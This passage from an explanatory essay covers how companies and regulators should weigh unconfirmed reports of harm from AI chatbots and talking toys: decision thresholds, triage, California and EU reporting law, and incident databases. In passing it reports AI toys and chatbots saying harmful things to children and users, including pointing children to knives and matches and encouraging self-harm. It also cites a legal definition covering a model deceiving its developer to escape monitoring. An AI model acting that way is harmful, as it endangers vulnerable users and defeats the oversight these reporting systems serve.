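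If withdrawing the talking bear would do $3 million of good when the bear is dangerous and $2 million of harm when it is not, the threshold is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. If a false public accusation would do four times as much harm as a true one would do good, the threshold is 80 percent. Telling the police that a particular neighbor was the man in the baby monitor could ruin an innocent person. If that harm is 19 times the benefit of a correct identification, the threshold is 95 percent. Other plausible figures would change these thresholds but leave them far above 0.05 percent.

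The wording of an accusation can change how certain someone needs to be before making it. The Seattle parents could tell the police that their daughter had described a man's voice and that the camera had turned to face the room. Both statements would be accurate even if there was no intruder, so the parents needed much less certainty to make them than to name somebody.

When a report is easy to check, a company also seldom has to take drastic action on the first day's evidence. At a 10 percent probability, withdrawing the bear would be premature, but reading a reliable log would remove most of the doubt about what the girl heard. The case for withdrawal would still depend on the tendency claim, because the point of withdrawing the bear is to protect other children.

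### From a reply to a recall

A company can therefore start with steps that do little harm if the report is false and take stronger ones as the evidence improves. For the bear that begged a girl not to leave for school, the steps might look like this.

| Response | What the company does | How much belief it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Writes back with a case number and the name of a person | None |
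| Preserve logs | Copies the sessions from that week | Almost none |
| Check | Reads that morning's session | A fraction of 1 percent |
| Search for similar reports | Looks for begging in other complaints, then in a sample of sessions | Slightly more, since this involves other families' data |
| Restrict a feature | Switches off the instruction to act sad at goodbyes | A serious possibility, if the change is narrow and easy to undo |
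| Notify | Tells owners or a regulator what it knows and doesn't know | A reasonable likelihood, or a suspicion if somebody may be in danger |
| Recall | Stops sales and asks families to return the bears | Strong evidence of a dangerous or widespread fault |

Companies can take these steps out of order. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sex in detail. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, reviewed it for about a week and put it back on sale. The company had much better evidence than one parent's word, because PIRG's testers had got the answers themselves. A week's pause also costs much less than a permanent withdrawal, so it needs less evidence.

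When several reports arrive together, the company should first examine the one where delay has the highest expected harm, which may not be the one most likely to be true. Suppose one family says that its toy bear begs. This is 80 percent likely to be true and does $100 of harm a day if so. Another family says that a man spoke through the nursery camera last night. This is only 5 percent likely, but if true, a stranger can still watch the child, and each day of delay does $20,000 of harm. The expected harm from waiting a day is $80 for the bear and $1,000 for the camera, so the company should examine the camera report first.

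Reports of severe harm or continued exposure move up the order because each day's delay can do more damage. A toy that a child sleeps with tonight is more urgent than an identical toy in a locked cupboard, and a parent can often end the exposure by switching the device off while the company investigates. An intruder who still has access is especially urgent because he can do something worse than he has already done. The company can end all remote sessions and have the owner set a new password before it knows whether the report is true. This takes the family a few minutes.

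An old complaint with no continuing danger can usually wait, once someone has preserved its log.

### The case against low thresholds

The obvious objection to examining every report is cost. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter on safety reporting, cites an estimate that NASA's aviation reporting system spent about $3 million a year analyzing 30,000 reports, or $100 each. At that price, examining the estimated 850,000 adverse events a year in Britain's National Health Service would have cost $85 million a year. A chatbot with a billion users could receive far more than 850,000 complaints a year.

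A large total is acceptable if the checks prevent enough harm to justify the expense. The objection is stronger when there aren't enough trained people, because checking one report then means leaving a more important one unread. A company in that position should rank reports by the loss each check would prevent and work down the list as far as it can. It can also make checks cheaper. For a few cents, a program could find the session and search it for the reported words, so engineers would read only the matches and the cases where the log is missing.

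Checks that take little effort might also encourage a flood of worthless reports, like the one that led curl to end its bug bounty. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that important reports can get lost among trivial ones when an official reporting system's criteria are too broad. They suggest starting with a narrow definition of what to report and requiring more documentation for more severe incidents. The documentation requirement is sensible for companies, but if it applied to users, parents whose children were in the most danger would have to do the most paperwork.

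The threshold formula also seems to reward exaggeration. If *L* is large enough, almost any probability exceeds *C* ÷ *L*, so a user could get priority by claiming that a chatbot is about to start a war. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. The best reply is that a bigger claim is usually less likely to be true. A claim of 1,000 times the harm deserves no extra priority if it is 1,000 times less probable, or if a log check could not help prevent the harm.

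With a low threshold, the company also reads more private conversations, many of them because of false reports. It can include this intrusion in *C*. Adding $500 for it raises the threshold in the first example from 0.05 to 0.55 percent, which is still low. The intrusion is small when users ask the company to read their own session, but much greater when someone complains about another person's account, since a jealous former partner could use a false report to have a stranger read someone's chats. Complaints about another person's account should therefore require more evidence unless somebody may be in immediate danger.

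Needless restrictions are harder to address. Each one makes the product slightly less useful to everyone, and the people who lose a feature may care about it a great deal, as Replika's users did. Companies also have little reason to lift a restriction once the complaints stop. Giving every emergency restriction an expiry date would help, because someone would then have to find evidence for keeping the restriction.

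A hasty remedy may also cause new problems. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes a pilot who landed with the wheels up because noise-cancelling headphones had masked the warning horn. The pilot recommended keeping one ear uncovered during landing. Another pilot, writing to a similar British reporting scheme, complained that this practice was itself a safety risk. Both had noticed a real problem, but the first pilot's remedy left the unsuitable headphones in use.

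The case for a $50 check is stronger when it rests on the harm alleged in the report than when it rests on the idea that minor incidents warn of major ones, which some people use to defend low thresholds. An early study of workplace accidents proposed that for every serious accident there are about 30 lesser injuries and 300 near misses. But *Motivations for Incident Reporting* also cites an analysis of reports from Scottish railway staff that casts doubt on using one kind of incident to predict another. Technical faults made up 21 percent of the causes of near misses but 1 percent of the causes of unsafe acts by staff. Management problems made up 30 percent of the causes of near misses and 54 percent of the causes of unsafe acts. Fixing everything that causes rude chatbot replies might likewise do nothing to prevent dangerous ones.

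### California's reporting channel

In a June 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend an *adverse event reporting system*, like those for medicines and aircraft, in which developers must report certain harms and users may. Reports would go to the agencies that already regulate the relevant field. They acknowledge that some evidence suggests even people legally required to report often don't, as with vaccine reactions, so they suggest incentives such as protection from punishment.

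Two of their aims conflict. They want the system to reveal harms that regulators had not thought of, but they also want it to begin with a narrow list of harms. They propose reviewing the reports regularly and widening the list. This can work only if people send in reports that fall outside the list and somebody reads them.

California adopted a version of this system that September. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for confidential reports. The form must include the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's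 internal use of a model, and why it qualifies as critical.

The reporter doesn't need a recording or a transcript, but very few alarming experiences qualify. The law's definition covers four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a frontier model's internal parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage, in certain listed ways
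- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

Under California law, a developer that discovers a critical incident must report it within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Farah Nasser's report about Grok, Daniel Swenson's about his robot vacuum and Allan Brooks's about ChatGPT would not qualify as critical incidents. The state "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public, and the reporting rules don't require anyone to reply to the person who submitted a report.

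### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for companies' reports and the public's complaints. The main duty on companies is in *Article 73*, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health, to national authorities. Providers must report as soon as they establish a reasonable likelihood that the system was a cause, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, they must report as soon as they suspect the system was a cause, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

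The article doesn't specify whether a single unconfirmed complaint makes a provider "aware". If it does, any email alleging a death could start the reporting period; otherwise, a provider could delay its report by failing to investigate. The article lets providers send an incomplete report first, which suggests they should not wait until they have confirmed every fact. It also forbids them to alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. A company in Amazon's position after the penny challenge could still fix the fault promptly, but would have to notify the authorities first.

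This duty currently applies to almost nothing. Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but a 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, which can include toys. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same two dates. Ordinary chatbots are not on the list of high-risk uses anyway.

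Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a different duty. Since August 2025, they have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Its deadlines range from two days for critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health, and a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. The code also suggests that companies look for incidents in news stories, social media posts and user reports. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general purpose AI*. A mother's complaint that a chatbot had persuaded her son to stop his medication and he was then hospitalized could lead to such a report if the company took it seriously.

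Article 85 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act complain to an authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't require a reply. The complaint must allege a breach of the Act, such as exploiting a child's age in a way that causes significant harm, and a frightening sentence from a chatbot is not necessarily a breach.

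The amendment makes the AI Office responsible for most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the office's online complaint form, which asks for the country and a detailed description. Users can't use it to complain that a company broke the rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents. Complaints about a talking toy would normally go to a national authority.

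The AI Office can do far more with a weak report than the person who sends it can. It can demand information in response to a complaint before opening a formal investigation, and it can order a company to keep records. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The amendment on EUR-Lex gives the public no similar right to an answer.

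### Companion, consumer and product-safety rules

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California specifically required reports of AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027. Most complaints about chatbots and toys in the United States therefore fall under other laws.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't create an office to receive complaints, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A lawsuit is the only route here that normally forces the company to respond.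 From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

The FTC doesn't require people who complain to provide proof, and it can use their complaints to decide which companies to question. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The FTC can issue these orders without first showing that a company has broken the law.

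For physical products, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a public database, SaferProducts.gov, where parents, doctors, child-care workers and others can report an injury or a risk of one. They must describe the product and the harm, and affirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge. The agency normally sends the report to the manufacturer within five business days and publishes it about ten business days later, with any comment from the manufacturer. It does not guarantee that the reports are accurate. This is a good way to handle an unconfirmed claim, because readers can see both the allegation and any reply. The database would cover a toy bear that tells a child where to find matches, but probably not one that begs her to stay home, because that does not pose a clear risk of injury.

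The channels differ most in what they offer the person who reports.

| Channel | Who may or must report | What they need to show | Deadline | Must anyone answer the reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers must, anyone may | Reasons the incident is "critical" | Developers: 15 days or 24 hours; public: none | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reasonable likelihood of a causal link, or suspicion after a death | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
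| EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable models | Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days | No |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Grounds to think someone broke the Act | None | Not under the article itself |
| California SB 243 | Injured people may sue | A violation that caused an injury | Ordinary time limits for lawsuits | The company, in court |
| FTC | Anyone | Nothing beyond the complaint | None | No |
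| CPSC | Manufacturers must, the public may | Public: a description of harm or risk; companies: information that reasonably supports a dangerous defect | Companies: 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate; public: none | No, but the manufacturer may comment publicly |

A parent can use several of these at once, and should still write to the company first if its log may soon disappear.

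### How incident databases treat unconfirmed claims

Reports can also reach the public through AI incident databases, which are much easier to search than most government files. Three of the largest are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). All three rely mainly on published news, so a support ticket usually appears in them only after a journalist writes about it.

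AIID, AIAAIC and AIM label uncertainty differently. AIID puts the word "alleged" before the companies and victims it lists. AIAAIC collects "controversies" as well as incidents, which leaves room for disputed events. AIM separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where harm could happen. None of these labels shows how strong the evidence is, and AIM's distinction can mislead. Nasser described something that had already happened, so her report did not fit AIM's definition of a hazard, which may be why an unverified conversation came to count as "a realized harm".

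Uncertainty can also disappear when researchers process the entries. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to list the responses mentioned in 9,705 entries from the three databases. They then had a second model compare 375 of the resulting statements with the original articles. The second model classified 87 percent as faithful, and most of the rest had lost a hedge or an attribution. For example, "The company said it had removed the feature" could become "The company removed the feature".

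The study used only one article for each entry, usually the first, so it would miss a later confirmation or correction. The model found no response in about 2,800 entries and labelled these "No mitigation taken". Some of the companies involved may have responded later or fixed the fault without telling anyone. Popchanovska and colleagues describe their results as a record of publicly reported responses that does not show whether anyone carried them out or if they worked.

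They are less convincing about denials, which they group separately because denial can delay a remedy and prolong harm. That reasoning holds when the complaint is true. But Google was right to deny that it had told a depressed user to jump off a bridge, and that denial would be grouped with dishonest ones. A count of denials therefore can't show how often companies stonewall.

Mengesha and colleagues focus more on what can be inferred from the number of entries. That number depends on use and publicity as well as harm, so they propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing how each changes. If recorded cases rise by 50 percent while use doubles, harm per use has fallen by a quarter, provided the share of cases that reach the database has stayed the same, which is doubtful after a widely publicized lawsuit.

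Their own example shows how little we can learn from counting entries. They searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. Almost all of the increase in estimated cases therefore came from entries that did not describe an individual user's experience.

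Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded cases as a firm minimum, which is right only if those cases are real. A database that includes false alarms could list more cases than actually occurred, especially for a rare harm that attracts rumors. Their rule for weak evidence is better. If experts can't agree on an estimate, or the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate and says so.

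A database could apply the same rule to individual entries by recording whether anyone has checked the log, what the company said about it, and when an editor last looked for new evidence. Nasser's entry would be marked "unconfirmed" until someone produced the session log or established that it no longer existed.
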